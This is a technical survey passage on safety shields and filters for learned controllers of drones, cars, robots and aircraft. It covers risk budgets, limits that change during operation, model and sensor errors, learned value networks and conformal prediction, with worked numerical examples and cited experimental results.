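Grading safe sets by the drone's physical state alone cannot account for whether it has already taken a shortcut. The drone reaches the second passage with the same position and speed whether it took a shortcut or a detour earlier, so it falls in the same band and has the same permitted actions. If those actions include the second shortcut, the total risk can reach 27.1 per cent. Forbidding that shortcut would also restrict a drone that has taken no risk so far.

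A designer can fix this by grading pairs $(s,q)$ of a state and its remaining budget:

| Grade | Condition | What the shield has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $q \ge \text{worst}(s)$ | nothing |
| Cautionary | $\text{risk}(s) \le q < \text{worst}(s)$ | allow only what the budget covers |
| Limit out of reach | $q < \text{risk}(s)$ | never let the system get here |

The drone starts in the cautionary band, with a budget of 20 per cent and a worst case of 27.1 per cent. A detour takes it into the normal set by lowering the worst case to 19 per cent. A shortcut lowers the worst case by the same amount but leaves the drone in the cautionary band, because it also reduces the budget to 11.1 per cent.

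These sets are nested in the way an earlier section required. The shield can keep the system out of the third grade forever, and a system in the normal set can stay there whatever the controller does, since the budget covers the worst the controller could do. But if a machine runs for a long time, a bad enough controller will almost certainly cause a failure eventually. $\text{worst}(s)$ is then close to 1 everywhere, and the normal set is practically empty. The designer would have to use a looser boundary, such as a budget of ten times the unavoidable risk, and accept that the system may leave the normal set.

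### The case for a simple threshold

A threshold that depends only on the current state has practical advantages. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes how a program calculates all the risks once, before training, and stores them. The shield then only looks up a number and compares it with the threshold. If the threshold is too strict, the designer can change it without recalculating the risks. In the slippery grid world with lava, thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent both kept the number of falls during training small.

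The decisions are also easier to explain. In Rieder and colleagues' approach, an operator can ask why the shield blocked an action and get a small tree of the action's possible consequences. In their example, the shield stops a vehicle at position 3 from holding its speed because there is an object at position 7. The tree shows that holding its speed would take the vehicle to position 5, where even braking leads to a collision within two steps. The same explanation applies every time the vehicle is in that situation. With a risk budget, the shield might block an action that it had previously allowed in the same situation, and the explanation would have to include everything the vehicle had done since the start of its trip.

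For a short mission, a simple threshold can even guarantee the total. By the identity above, if no choice adds more than

$$\frac{\nu - \text{risk}(s_0)}{N}$$

to the risk over $N$ steps, the total stays within $\nu$. With 50 steps, no unavoidable risk and a limit of 5 per cent, each choice may add 0.1 percentage points. This suits a controller that takes many small risks of similar size, but not one that needs a single large one. The drone has two choices and 10 points to spend, so each choice may add 5. Each shortcut adds 9, and the shield blocks both, although the drone could afford one.

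A looser threshold can work well in a particular case. On the large drone task, the additive threshold allowed 91.5 per cent of the reward-trained controller's choices, more than the shield built from a million steps of history, and the system still failed less often than the limit permitted. But this result depends on the controller, so a designer who relies on a loose threshold has to measure the risk of the controller and shield together, and again whenever the controller is retrained.

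## What happens when the limits must change during operation?

A shield may have to tighten its limits on commands for two reasons. In the examples so far, the safety boundary stayed fixed and the car moved towards it, so fewer commands remained safe. The boundary can also move towards the system, for example when ice forms on the road, a heavy load lengthens the braking distance, a brake circuit fails, or new measurements show that the model was too optimistic.

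### Doomed without having moved

A car that can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If it is 15 metres from a wall, it can stop with 5 metres to spare. If ice then reduces its maximum deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance $v^2/(2a)$ grows to 25 metres. The car's position and speed have not changed, but it will now hit the wall at 6.3 metres per second even with full braking. The ice makes a collision unavoidable for every car travelling at this speed between 10 and 25 metres from the wall.

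The shield's calculations were correct for the old brakes, so computing the same kernel more accurately would not have helped. One solution is to treat the available deceleration as a third state variable, alongside distance and speed, and its loss as a disturbance. The usual procedure for finding the kernel then accounts for the change. However, this adds a dimension to the grid, and if the loss can happen at any time, the car must always drive as if it were about to happen.

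### Staying safe under both sets of limits

Let $V_{\text{old}}$ and $V_{\text{new}}$ be the viability kernels before and after the change. If the change can come at any time, the system must already be in $V_{\text{new}}$ when it does. The shield therefore needs a set $W$ that meets two conditions:

- $W \subseteq V_{\text{old}} \cap V_{\text{new}}$;
- the actions available before the change can keep the system in $W$.

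The second condition keeps the system in $W$ until the change. The first condition then ensures that the new shield takes over in a state from which it can avoid failure forever.

If the new limits only tighten the old ones, $W$ can be all of $V_{\text{new}}$. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² can also brake at 2 m/s², so whatever keeps it safe with weak brakes also works with strong ones. Fisac and colleagues prove a similar result for disturbances. If a controller can hold the system in a set against a wide range of disturbances, it can also do so against a narrower range. In the example, a car moving at 10 metres per second has to stay at least 25 metres from the wall. The normal set in the grading by braking effort requires the same distance, so a car that stays in its normal set is also prepared for this loss of braking. If the shield takes half a second to notice the ice, the car needs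 another 5 metres.

Driving this way all the time would be needlessly cautious if ice is rare. If the shield receives advance warning of ice, it can wait until then to move the car into $V_{\text{new}}$. From 15 metres away at 10 metres per second, this takes 0.85 seconds of full braking on dry road, so a 0.85-second warning is enough. From 11 metres at the same speed, it takes 1.5 seconds.

Loosening the limits needs no such preparation, because every state that was safe before is still safe afterwards, but there is a risk of loosening them by mistake.

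### Checking the model in flight

The shield often has to detect the change from the machine's behaviour alone. Fisac and colleagues add a check for this to their shield, which uses the safety value function $V(x)$. They write the motion as $\dot x = f(x, u, d(x))$, where the unknown function $d(x)$ represents everything the model leaves out. For a quadrotor flying up and down, $d(x)$ is an extra vertical acceleration that depends on height and speed.

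They estimate $d$ with a **Gaussian process**, a statistical method that reconstructs an unknown function from scattered, noisy measurements. For each state it gives an estimate $\bar d(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is small near past measurements and large far from them. The shield then assumes that the disturbance lies in the interval

$$\hat D(x) = [\,\bar d(x) - z\,\sigma(x),\ \ \bar d(x) + z\,\sigma(x)\,]$$

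with $z \approx 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, and computes $V$ for the worst disturbance in this interval. A wider interval gives a smaller safe set.

Recomputing $V$ took about two seconds on the quadrotor and can take minutes on other systems, so a faster check runs in between. It uses the latest measurements to update the probability that the interval is still right at the current state:

$$\lambda(x) = P\big(d(x) \in \hat D(x) \mid \text{all measurements so far}\big)$$

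Just after a recomputation, $\lambda$ is 95 per cent everywhere. Suppose the interval at some state runs from $-1$ to $1$, and new measurements shift the estimate from 0 to 0.8 while the standard deviation stays the same. Then $\lambda$ drops to about 65 per cent. The learned controller acts only while $V(x) > 0$ and $\lambda(x)$ is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise the safe controller takes over, even if the system is far from the computed boundary. If the threshold is close to 95 per cent, small deviations interrupt the learned controller, while a low threshold lets the system continue longer with a wrong model.

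The check gives only a local guarantee. With probability at least $\lambda(x)$, the safe action keeps $V$ from falling at that moment, but this doesn't guarantee safety later in the flight. Fisac and colleagues also describe a stronger check, which calculates the probability that the interval is correct everywhere on a surface $V = c$ between the system and the boundary. Being correct there would be enough to keep the system safe permanently. But their numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points, so they flew with the local check.

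In one flight, the shield started with a cautious disturbance interval of $\pm 1.5$ metres per second squared and recomputed it from flight data. The first update used only ten seconds of data and produced a safe set that was too large. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new interval. The safe controller intervened several times and kept the aircraft away from the ground until a second update, based on twenty seconds of data, produced a smaller safe set. After that, low confidence caused no more interventions.

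Another experiment tested a change that nobody had modelled. A lighter quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path with a fixed interval of $\pm 2$ metres per second squared. After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan on the ground that blew at the aircraft from the side and slightly upwards. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With it, the safe controller took over as the aircraft descended into the airflow, and the quadrotor stayed out of that region for the rest of the flight.

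The paper shows one flight of each kind, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure its reliability. The set-up also suited the check, because the fan's effect grew as the aircraft came lower. The first suspicious measurements therefore arrived while the aircraft still had height to spare, and the safe response was to climb out of the disturbed air. A car whose brake fault shows up only when it brakes gets no such gradual warning.

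### When new obstacles come into view

The safety rule can also change while the machine stays the same. A robot in an unknown building discovers new obstacles as it moves, and each one changes the constraint set. Computing a shield in advance for every possible arrangement is infeasible, because if each of 400 grid cells may contain an obstacle, there are $2^{400}$ arrangements. Recomputing the shield from scratch at every step is slow.

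Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, divide the work:

1. Before operation, compute the most permissive shield for each basic rule on its own, such as "avoid cell 17".
2. During operation, look up the shields for all the rules now in force and keep only the actions that every one of them permits.
3. Remove any dead ends this leaves, using the usual procedure for finding a kernel.

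The third step is necessary because two rules can each leave a safe action available but together leave none. In an earlier example, a car 30 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second could escape only by swerving. If a truck is parked on one side, the car can still swerve to the other. With trucks on both sides, the shield for each truck permits only the swerve that the other shield forbids. The combined shield must keep the car from getting into that position.

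Corsi and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the same result as starting from scratch. An action that is safe under all the rules together is safe under each of them, so the second step never discards an action that the final shield would permit. The third step is faster than starting from scratch because most unsafe actions are already gone.

They tested the method in simulation on a wheeled robot with three state variables. Before operation, building the grid model alone took from 2 minutes 12 seconds for the coarsest grid to 9 minutes 35 seconds for the finest. During operation, each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, up to five times faster than recomputing the shield. That is still slow for this robot, which is modeled in time steps of a tenth of a second. A real robot would have to pause or use a coarser grid while it waited for an update.

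Each time the shield is updated, the robot must also be in a state that the new shield can handle. Corsi and colleagues ensure this by treating all space outside the robot's view as unsafe. The robot may then make a move only if it could stay safe afterward within the space it sees now. If the obstacles do not move, later observations can only add free space.

For the car, this rule sets a speed limit. If the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it may drive at up to 20 metres per second with 40 metres of visible road, and at up to 10 with 10 metres. If fog suddenly cuts the view from 40 metres to 10 while the car is driving at 20 metres per second, a shield that uses only the current view finds no safe action. A shield that has stored the earlier view can still stop the car within the 40 metres that were clear, as long as nothing has moved into its path.

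In some of the simulations, the robot got stuck and made no further progress. Corsi and colleagues call this a known problem with shields.

### Limits that loosen as knowledge grows

Sometimes the machine starts with little knowledge and strict limits, which the shield can relax as measurements come in. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let an expert write the shield as a formula with bounds on unknown quantities. The expert proves the formula safe for any correct bounds, and during operation the shield only inserts the current bounds.

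In their first example, a train must stop before a given point. Its actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $u$ is the command and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. If the strongest braking command is $B$, the train can count on a deceleration of

$$b = \theta_{\min} B - \varphi_{\max}$$

Suppose $B$ is 5 metres per second squared and the only bounds known at first are $\theta \ge 0.5$ and $\varphi \le 0.5$. The train can then rely on a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. Once measurements show that $\theta \ge 0.9$ and $\varphi \le 0.1$, it can rely on 4.4 metres per second squared and needs only 11.4 metres to stop from the same speed.

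Feng and colleagues require that a safe state stay safe as knowledge improves. The formula above satisfies this because tighter bounds can only increase $b$. The requirement rules out the problem from the start of this section, but only for quantities that are constant. If the brakes fade during the journey, a bound that was correct may become wrong, and the shield has no rule for withdrawing what it has already allowed.

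Variation is easier to handle when its maximum rate is known. In a second example, suppose the slope of the track changes the train's acceleration by an unknown amount, up to 0.3 metres per second squared. With brakes of 1 metre per second squared, a train at 20 metres per second then needs 286 metres to stop in the worst case. Now suppose the effect at the train's position is at most 0.05 and changes by at most 0.0005 per metre of track. Within 286 metres it cannot exceed about 0.19, so the train can stop in 248 metres. As the train moves on, the bound on the effect increases by 0.0005 per metre until the next measurement. The same method should work for brakes that fade at a known maximum rate.

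Because measurements are noisy, every new bound has some chance of being wrong. The designer limits the total probability of error to a **safety budget** $\epsilon$, and each update uses part of it. By the union bound from the previous section, the whole run is then safe with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. If an update is allowed a one-in-a-million chance of error and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a bound from one measurement needs a margin of $4.75\,\sigma$. Averaging 25 measurements reduces the margin to $0.95\,\sigma$. When the budget is used up, the bounds stay as they are and still protect the train.

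The learner can decide when to update and which measurements to average, but it must choose before seeing their values. Otherwise it could select measurements that happened to look favourable, and the stated error probability would no longer hold. For the same reason, it may not reuse a measurement in a later update. Large batches reduce noise, but on irregular track their older measurements come from places with a different slope. In the tests, the learner found batch sizes that did at least as well as the better of two fixed rules.

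The table compares average results for agents without a shield, with a shield whose bounds stay fixed, and with the adaptive shield. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Simulated task | No shield: reward | No shield: crashes in training | Fixed bounds: reward | Adaptive: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train, irregular tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
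| Train, regular tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 94 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in training or testing. On the train tasks, the adaptive shield recovered between half and nine tenths of the reward lost under fixed bounds. In the river task, the robot does not know where the bridge is and can see it only from nearby with its lamp on. It never crosses under fixed bounds, because it can never establish that any crossing point is safe. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. In the last task, the other aircraft may or may not follow the standard avoidance rules. The agent treats it as hostile until its behaviour shows that it is cooperating, and can then manoeuvre more gently.

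The shield increased training time by at most 15 per cent. The main burden is the expert's work. The case studies required 32 proofs, of which a theorem prover completed 27 with little or no help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can do each of the other five in under an hour. The simulated worlds were designed to satisfy the proofs' assumptions, but on a real railway someone would have to justify the maximum change in slope and the noise model.

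### Weakening the task after a fault

After a fault, a machine may no longer be able to meet all its requirements. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe and colleagues, 2024) gives each requirement an ideal value and a minimum acceptable one. The paper's example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. If the vehicle loses sight of the pipe, it should find it again within 5 seconds, or 15 at worst. Its thrusters should deliver 100 newtons, or 50 at worst.

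When a fault occurs, an optimiser searches for the smallest reduction in the requirement that the vehicle can still meet, and a plan for meeting it. If the remaining thrusters can deliver 80 newtons, it lowers the requirement to about 80 rather than straight to 50. When conditions improve, it searches for the largest increase the vehicle can meet. In 100 simulated missions with random faults and changes in visibility, the vehicle inspected 86 metres of pipe on average, compared with 50 for an existing method with fixed responses, although the new method's results varied more. The optimiser added 0.35 seconds to each control cycle, which left little spare time in half-second cycles. It failed to find a solution in less than 2 per cent of the adaptation cycles.

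Chu and colleagues state that their method is unsuitable for hard safety requirements such as collision avoidance. A shield should therefore relax the task and leave the safety rule unchanged. If the car's maximum braking deceleration drops from 5 to 2 metres per second squared and its sensors reach 40 metres ahead, the shield should lower the car's top speed from 20 to 12.6 metres per second. It should not reduce the required gap to the wall, even if that gap has become difficult to keep.

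Restoring full performance requires more caution than reducing it. Lowering the speed limit after a false alarm makes the car late, but raising it after a false all-clear can again leave the car 15 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, when it needs 25 metres to stop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned controllers, recommends that a robot resume normal work only after the fault is resolved and an authorised person or system has approved it. It also recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts, since each retry can add wear, delay or further contact with people and objects.

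### When stopping is not the safe fallback

For a car in front of a wall, every plan for degraded operation can end in a standstill, because a parked car stays parked. A balancing robot can stand still only while its motors keep working. If we model it as an upside-down pendulum with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ankles, a lean of 1 degree grows to about 14 degrees one second after the ankle motors switch off. Standing still with the power off is therefore not an invariant set for this robot, so no backup controller can use it as an end state.

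The survey also covers robots that are carrying a person or holding something hot or fragile. Depending on the situation, it may be safer for the robot to retreat slowly, put the load down, reduce the contact force or move to a stable posture. The functions needed for these actions, such as balance and braking, should run on the robot itself so that they keep working if it loses its network connection or a cloud service.

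The best fallback also depends on what has failed. Suppose the car is 15 metres from an obstacle at 10 metres per second, and it can clear the obstacle by moving 2 metres sideways. If only the brakes are weak, the car can still accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared, and the swerve takes 10 metres. If ice has reduced its sideways grip in the same proportion as its braking, the swerve takes 15.8 metres, which is too far. The maximum deceleration is 2 metres per second squared in both cases, so a shield that records only that limit cannot determine whether the car can swerve in time.

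A fallback can also become unavailable. A drone with ten minutes of charge left that flies at 10 metres per second can get home from up to 6 kilometres away. A headwind of 4 metres per second reduces this to 3.6 kilometres, so a drone 5 kilometres out with nowhere else to land cannot get home and is in the same position as the car on ice. The survey therefore advises that a robot accept a task only if it has enough energy for both the task and a safe recovery.

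## What happens when the shield's model or sensors are wrong?

A drone that turns for home in good time still won't arrive if its battery gauge reads too high. Every guarantee described so far depends on assumptions, and they fall into four groups:

- The machine behaves as the model predicts, or at least within the assumed bounds.
- The shield's estimate of the state is right, or wrong by no more than a known amount.
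- The checks happen on time.
- The machine can carry out the correction that the shield sends.

A car moving at 10 metres per second, 10 metres from a wall, can just stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the brakes are 10 per cent weaker than modelled, it hits the wall at 3.2 metres per second. It hits at the same speed if the wall is 1 metre closer than the sensor reports, if the car is really moving at 10.5 metres per second, or if it starts braking a tenth of a second late. If the brakes don't respond, it hits at 10 metres per second.

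*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) states that its shield needs a cautious model of the robot's body and a trustworthy map of free space. It excludes unmodelled loads, blind spots and soft obstacles from any guarantee. If no proposed action passes the check, the robot tries to stop, then back up, then plan again and finally call a human, but stopping relies on the same assumptions as the check.

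### How wide must the cautionary band be?

A cautionary band can absorb small errors if it is wide enough. Let $m$ be the car's true margin, the distance that full braking would leave, and $\hat m$ the shield's estimate of it. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than $e$, and the margin can shrink by at most $\delta$ between two checks. The normal set contains the states with $\hat m \ge c$, so the band is $c$ metres wide. If the shield finds the car just inside the normal set, the true margin may be only $c - e$, and by the next check it may be $c - e - \delta$. The car can then still stop only if

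$$c \ \ge\ e + \delta$$

With a narrower band, the car can pass from a state that looks normal to a doomed one before the shield can react. If $e$ alone is larger than $c$, even a doomed car can look normal.

Suppose the distance sensor can be off by 0.5 metres and the speed sensor by 0.2 metres per second. At a measured 10 metres per second, the estimated margin can then be 0.9 metres too large. If the controller can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and the shield checks every tenth of a second, the margin can shrink by another 1.7 metres before the next check. The band must therefore be at least 2.6 metres wide at 10 metres per second, and at least 4.6 metres wide at 20. The 2-metre band from an earlier section is too narrow at both speeds. At 10 metres per second, a car with a measured margin of 2 metres may have a true margin of only 1.1 metres, and by the next check it may be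 0.6 metres short of the distance it needs to stop.

Grading by braking effort gives a band 15 metres wide at 10 metres per second, which is ample. But the width shrinks with the square of the speed, and below about 2.7 metres per second the band is too narrow for these errors. Starting the normal set 63 centimetres further from the wall makes it wide enough at every speed. If the brakes may also be up to 10 per cent weaker than modelled, the band has to be 3.8 metres wide at 10 metres per second.

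The rule needs a value for $e$. No band is wide enough for a camera system that overlooks the wall.

### When a push exceeds the assumed bound

Robust shields are usually designed on the assumption that disturbances never exceed a fixed strength, which the designer has to choose. In *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026), a simulated robot had to get through a crowd of five faster agents, which an adversary could briefly push towards it. Shields designed for weak pushes gave too little protection, while those designed for strong pushes kept the robot from making progress.

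So and colleagues replace the limit on strength with a limit on the total. For each state, they ask how much disturbance, added up over time, it would take to cause a failure while a fixed backup controller is in charge. For the car under full braking, the cheapest way to cause a crash is a single forward shove now, and the shove must add

$$J = \sqrt{2ad} - v$$

to its speed, where $a$ is the maximum deceleration, $d$ the distance and $v$ the speed. With a margin of 2 metres, that is 0.95 metres per second at a speed of 10 but only 0.49 at a speed of 20. The same margin in metres thus gives about half as much protection at twice the speed.

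Their simplest filter switches to the backup whenever $J$ is at or below a chosen budget $D$. If the system starts with $J \ge D$ and the total disturbance stays below $D$, it cannot fail. Suppose it did fail, and consider the last moment at which $J$ equalled $D$. The backup controlled the system from then on, and by the definition of $J$, a failure from that state requires a total disturbance of at least $D$, which contradicts the assumption.

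The guarantee suits short, hard pushes, but a steady wind eventually uses up any fixed budget, so it offers little assurance for long flights in bad weather. It also applies only to the exact $J$, whereas the tested filters used a neural approximation. In a test with six simulated robots, So and colleagues added a delay between command and motion that had been absent from training. Their filter performed best. A filter trained against disturbances of limited strength performed comparably at moderate delays but much worse at long ones.

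### Training a network in place of the grid

A legged robot can have 36 state variables, far too many for a grid. Researchers instead train a neural network to approximate $Q(x,u)$, the worst future margin after an action, as in the racing filter described earlier. Training uses recorded steps, each consisting of a state $x$, an action $u$ and the next state $x'$. For each one, the algorithm

1. looks up the present margin $l(x)$;
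2. uses the network to estimate the best value available from $x'$;
3. combines the two into a target, $y = (1-\gamma)\,l(x) + \gamma \min\{\,l(x),\ \max_{u'} Q(x',u')\}$;
4. adjusts the network so that $Q(x,u)$ moves closer to $y$.

With $\gamma = 1$, the target is the update rule that a grid solver uses, but a network that outputs the same very low number for every state also satisfies the equation. A $\gamma$ below 1 rules this out but makes the network overestimate safety. If the present margin is 10 metres and the best future margin is $-1$, the target with $\gamma = 0.9$ is $+0.1$, so a state where failure is unavoidable looks safe. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses $\gamma = 0.98$, which gives a target of $-0.78$ in this example.

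The network is also likely to be less accurate in states that were rare in training. Usually nobody knows how large its errors are, so a designer can't use the band-width rule.

Adversarial training makes the network more robust by giving it an opponent. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, train one network to keep the system safe and a second to choose the most harmful disturbance within a limit, after seeing the first network's action. A third estimates $Q(x,u,d)$, which now depends on the disturbance $d$ as well. The filter then corrects commands as the racing filter did, except that its condition must hold for the worst disturbance:

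$$\min_d\ Q(x,u,d) \ \ge\ \beta(V(x))$$

where $\beta(V)$ is an increasing function that is never larger than $V$, for example $0.9\,V$. With exact functions, this condition keeps the system safe from every state in the robust viability kernel. Searching for the worst $d$ in every cycle would take too long, so the filter uses the opponent network's answer instead. The guarantee then covers only disturbance strategies close to the one the opponent has learned, and only if that strategy is the worst among its neighbours.

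The filter was tested on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk forward while the opponent pushed its body with up to 50 newtons. A run failed if any corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground.

| | Runs without failure (of 50) |
|---|---|
| No filter | 16% |
| Last-resort filter | 38% |
| Barrier filter | 100% |

The last-resort filter waits until the estimated value reaches zero, so even a small error in the network makes it act too late. The barrier filter starts earlier, which leaves it a margin for error, as a wide cautionary band would. The test also favoured the barrier filter, because the pushes came from the same opponent network that the filter used for its predictions. Fifty runs are too few to establish a very low failure rate, and a different kind of push might do more harm.

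### Filters that work from camera images

A camera image contains too many numbers to serve as a state, so many recent filters use a **world model**. Its encoder compresses recent images into a shorter list of numbers called the latent state, and another part predicts the next latent state for a given action. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes how to train a filter with a world model and no simulator. A classifier learns to output positive numbers for images labelled safe and negative numbers for failures, and its output serves as the margin $l$. The value network then learns from imagined runs, in which the world model starts from five recorded steps and predicts up to 16 more.

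Errors in the world model carry over into the safety value. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that these errors can grow when the environment changes, and proposes adjusting the filter's caution according to how far the predicted latent states differ from those computed from the actual images. Another remedy treats every unfamiliar latent state as unsafe, but Huriot and colleagues object that this can keep a robot out of places that are new but safe.

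Compression can also remove information that safety depends on. A photograph of a wall 12 metres away looks much the same whether the car is moving at 10 metres per second, when it can still stop, or at 20, when it cannot. A filter that receives only this photograph has to treat both cars alike, so it is either unsafe for the faster car or too strict with the slower one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how much extra caution a filter needs because of the information missing from a given latent state. This missing information also means that a proof about latent states may not hold for the physical machine. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) looks for conditions under which it does, which depend on how the missing quantity changes over time.

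In tests, such filters reduce collisions but leave many. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter for several two-armed robots in simulation. They placed a drink carton in the robot's path and used a planner that ignored it, so 64.1 per cent of runs without the filter ended in contact. The filter reduced this to 39.8 per cent on the four robot types used in training and to 49.8 per cent on a fifth type left out of training. For one robot, the Piper, the filter cut the collision rate from 51.6 to 29.3 per cent when training included that robot, but raised it to 56.0 per cent when training left it out.

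The filter also fails the timing condition. One check takes 73 milliseconds on the graphics card used, but the robot needs a command every 40 milliseconds. The filter is therefore too slow for a moving arm, although a simulator can pause for each check.

A second filter from the same team takes its safety rule as a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid the milk box. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) report in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that it lowered the collision rate from 76 to 46 per cent in a task where a robot moves a block past obstacles. A version given exact object positions instead of images also collided in 46 per cent of runs, so poor vision cannot be the only cause of the remaining collisions. Vision did matter in a wiping task, where the filter lowered the rate from 84 per cent to 72 per cent with images and to 48 per cent with exact positions.

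In another test, the main controller steered the robot straight at the forbidden object. The robot hit it in 26 per cent of runs if the object was familiar from training and in 52 per cent if it was new. For wiping, the collision rates were 38 and 56 per cent.

The network also needs labels during training that identify which images show a failure. The team considered having vision-language models provide these labels and tested eleven of them on 500 images, half of which showed a violation. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56 per cent of the violations. Newer models may do better. The team instead used exact distances from the simulator to train its filter.

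### Conformal prediction

**Conformal prediction** measures how wrong any given network tends to be and turns the result into an error allowance. For example, if a network estimates the distance to a wall from an image, the designer might want an allowance that covers the network's error 95 per cent of the time.

1. Collect 99 images that played no part in the training, and measure the true distance for each.
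2. Record the network's error on each image and sort the errors by size.
3. Take the 95th smallest, say 0.8 metres.
4. For a new image with an estimate of 12 metres, report the whole range from 11.2 to 12.8 metres.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. The error therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the true distance lies in the reported range.

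The 95 per cent guarantee is an average over all images. If nine images in ten show daylight, the range could contain the true distance 99 per cent of the time by day and only 59 per cent at night. If the car moves to a country with different road surfaces, the guarantee no longer holds because the new images don't come from the same source.

### A shield for an aircraft that is unsure where it is

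In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) apply the method to an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. Their model has 15 states, one for each combination of five sideways positions and three headings, and the aircraft can steer left, right or straight ahead. They first compute an ordinary shield that allows an action if its risk over the next few steps is at most $\lambda$. A conformal version of the camera network then outputs a set of possible states instead of a single state, and the combined shield allows an action only if the ordinary shield allows it in every state in the set.

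If the set contains two neighbouring positions, one action usually suits both. But if it contains both the far left and far right edges, the aircraft may have no permitted action, in which case it counts as stuck in the model.

Scarbro and colleagues trained and calibrated the network on simulated camera images from a small wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft. They calculated how likely the aircraft was to fail or get stuck over runs of up to 30 steps, with the conformal shield and with one that uses only the network's single best guess. The aircraft generally failed less often with the conformal shield. At 95 per cent coverage, it rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with the other shield. At 99 and 99.5 per cent, it failed even less often, but the larger sets left it stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

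For a single image that resembles the calibration images, the set is guaranteed to contain the true state with the chosen probability. Scarbro and colleagues also want to guarantee that each permitted action probably leaves a safe way to continue, but they have not proved this. The shield changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which images it captures, while the calibration images came from random positions. They suggest recalibrating on new images collected with the shield on, but have not yet tried it.

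There is no guarantee for a whole run with this camera. At 95 per cent coverage, 30 images contain an average of 1.5 misses. Scarbro and colleagues prove that, with perfect perception, an aircraft that starts safe and never gets stuck fails within $n$ steps with probability at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. The risk compounds with each step, so even their strictest setting, $\lambda = 0.1$, only limits the probability of failure within 30 steps to 96 per cent.

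### Adjusting the threshold during the run

Successive images on a drive are not random draws from a fixed source, because each depends on the last. Huriot and colleagues therefore use a version of the method that corrects itself as it goes. Their filter has a learned safety value function and a learned backup controller, and it adjusts how high the estimated safety of an action must be before the action may go ahead:

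1. Before each step, the network estimates $Q$ for the requested action.
2. After the step, the filter uses the new image to calculate the training target $y$ and records by how much $Q$ was too high.
3. From all the errors so far, it picks an allowance $q$ that should cover a share $1-\alpha_t$ of them.
4. It permits the next requested action only if its $Q$ exceeds a basic threshold by at least $q$. Otherwise the backup controller acts.
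5. If the last allowance was too small, it lowers $\alpha_t$, which makes $q$ larger. If the allowance was large enough, it raises $\alpha_t$ slightly.

With the settings used for a simulated car, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a success raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when 20 per cent of steps are misses, which is the chosen target. After a long series of misses, the allowance becomes infinite and the backup takes over. The long-run share of misses therefore approaches the target for any data. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, the share is within 1.7 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps, but may still be 17 points off after 100.

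This guarantee holds only on average, so all the misses could fall in the ten seconds when the car is near a wall. It also doesn't limit the probability of a collision during a run, because a miss only means that the network's earlier estimate was higher than its later one. If the network fails to recognise a wall in both the old and new images, the two estimates agree and the filter registers no error. The learned backup has no safety proof either.

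The simulated car had to pass two obstacles. In three of the four tests, its speed or steering varied randomly in ways that training had not included. The table gives the average number of steps, out of roughly 600 per run, in which the learned safety value was below the threshold.

| | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
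| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

In a harder simulation with movable obstacles, the learned value was negative in 287 of 1,000 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and between 20 and 54 with the adaptive one, depending on the target. The car reached only about one goal per run with either filter, compared with 5.9 without one. Both experiments use the learned value as their measure, so they mainly show that the filter keeps that value high.

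### When the probabilities are known only within ranges

The earlier shields for random outcomes use the exact probability of each outcome. In practice these probabilities are estimated from data, and a shield that treats the estimates as exact can allow too much risk. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues uses a range for each probability and assumes the worst value in it. It then applies the risk-budget rule described earlier, so the controller can't exceed its budget as long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

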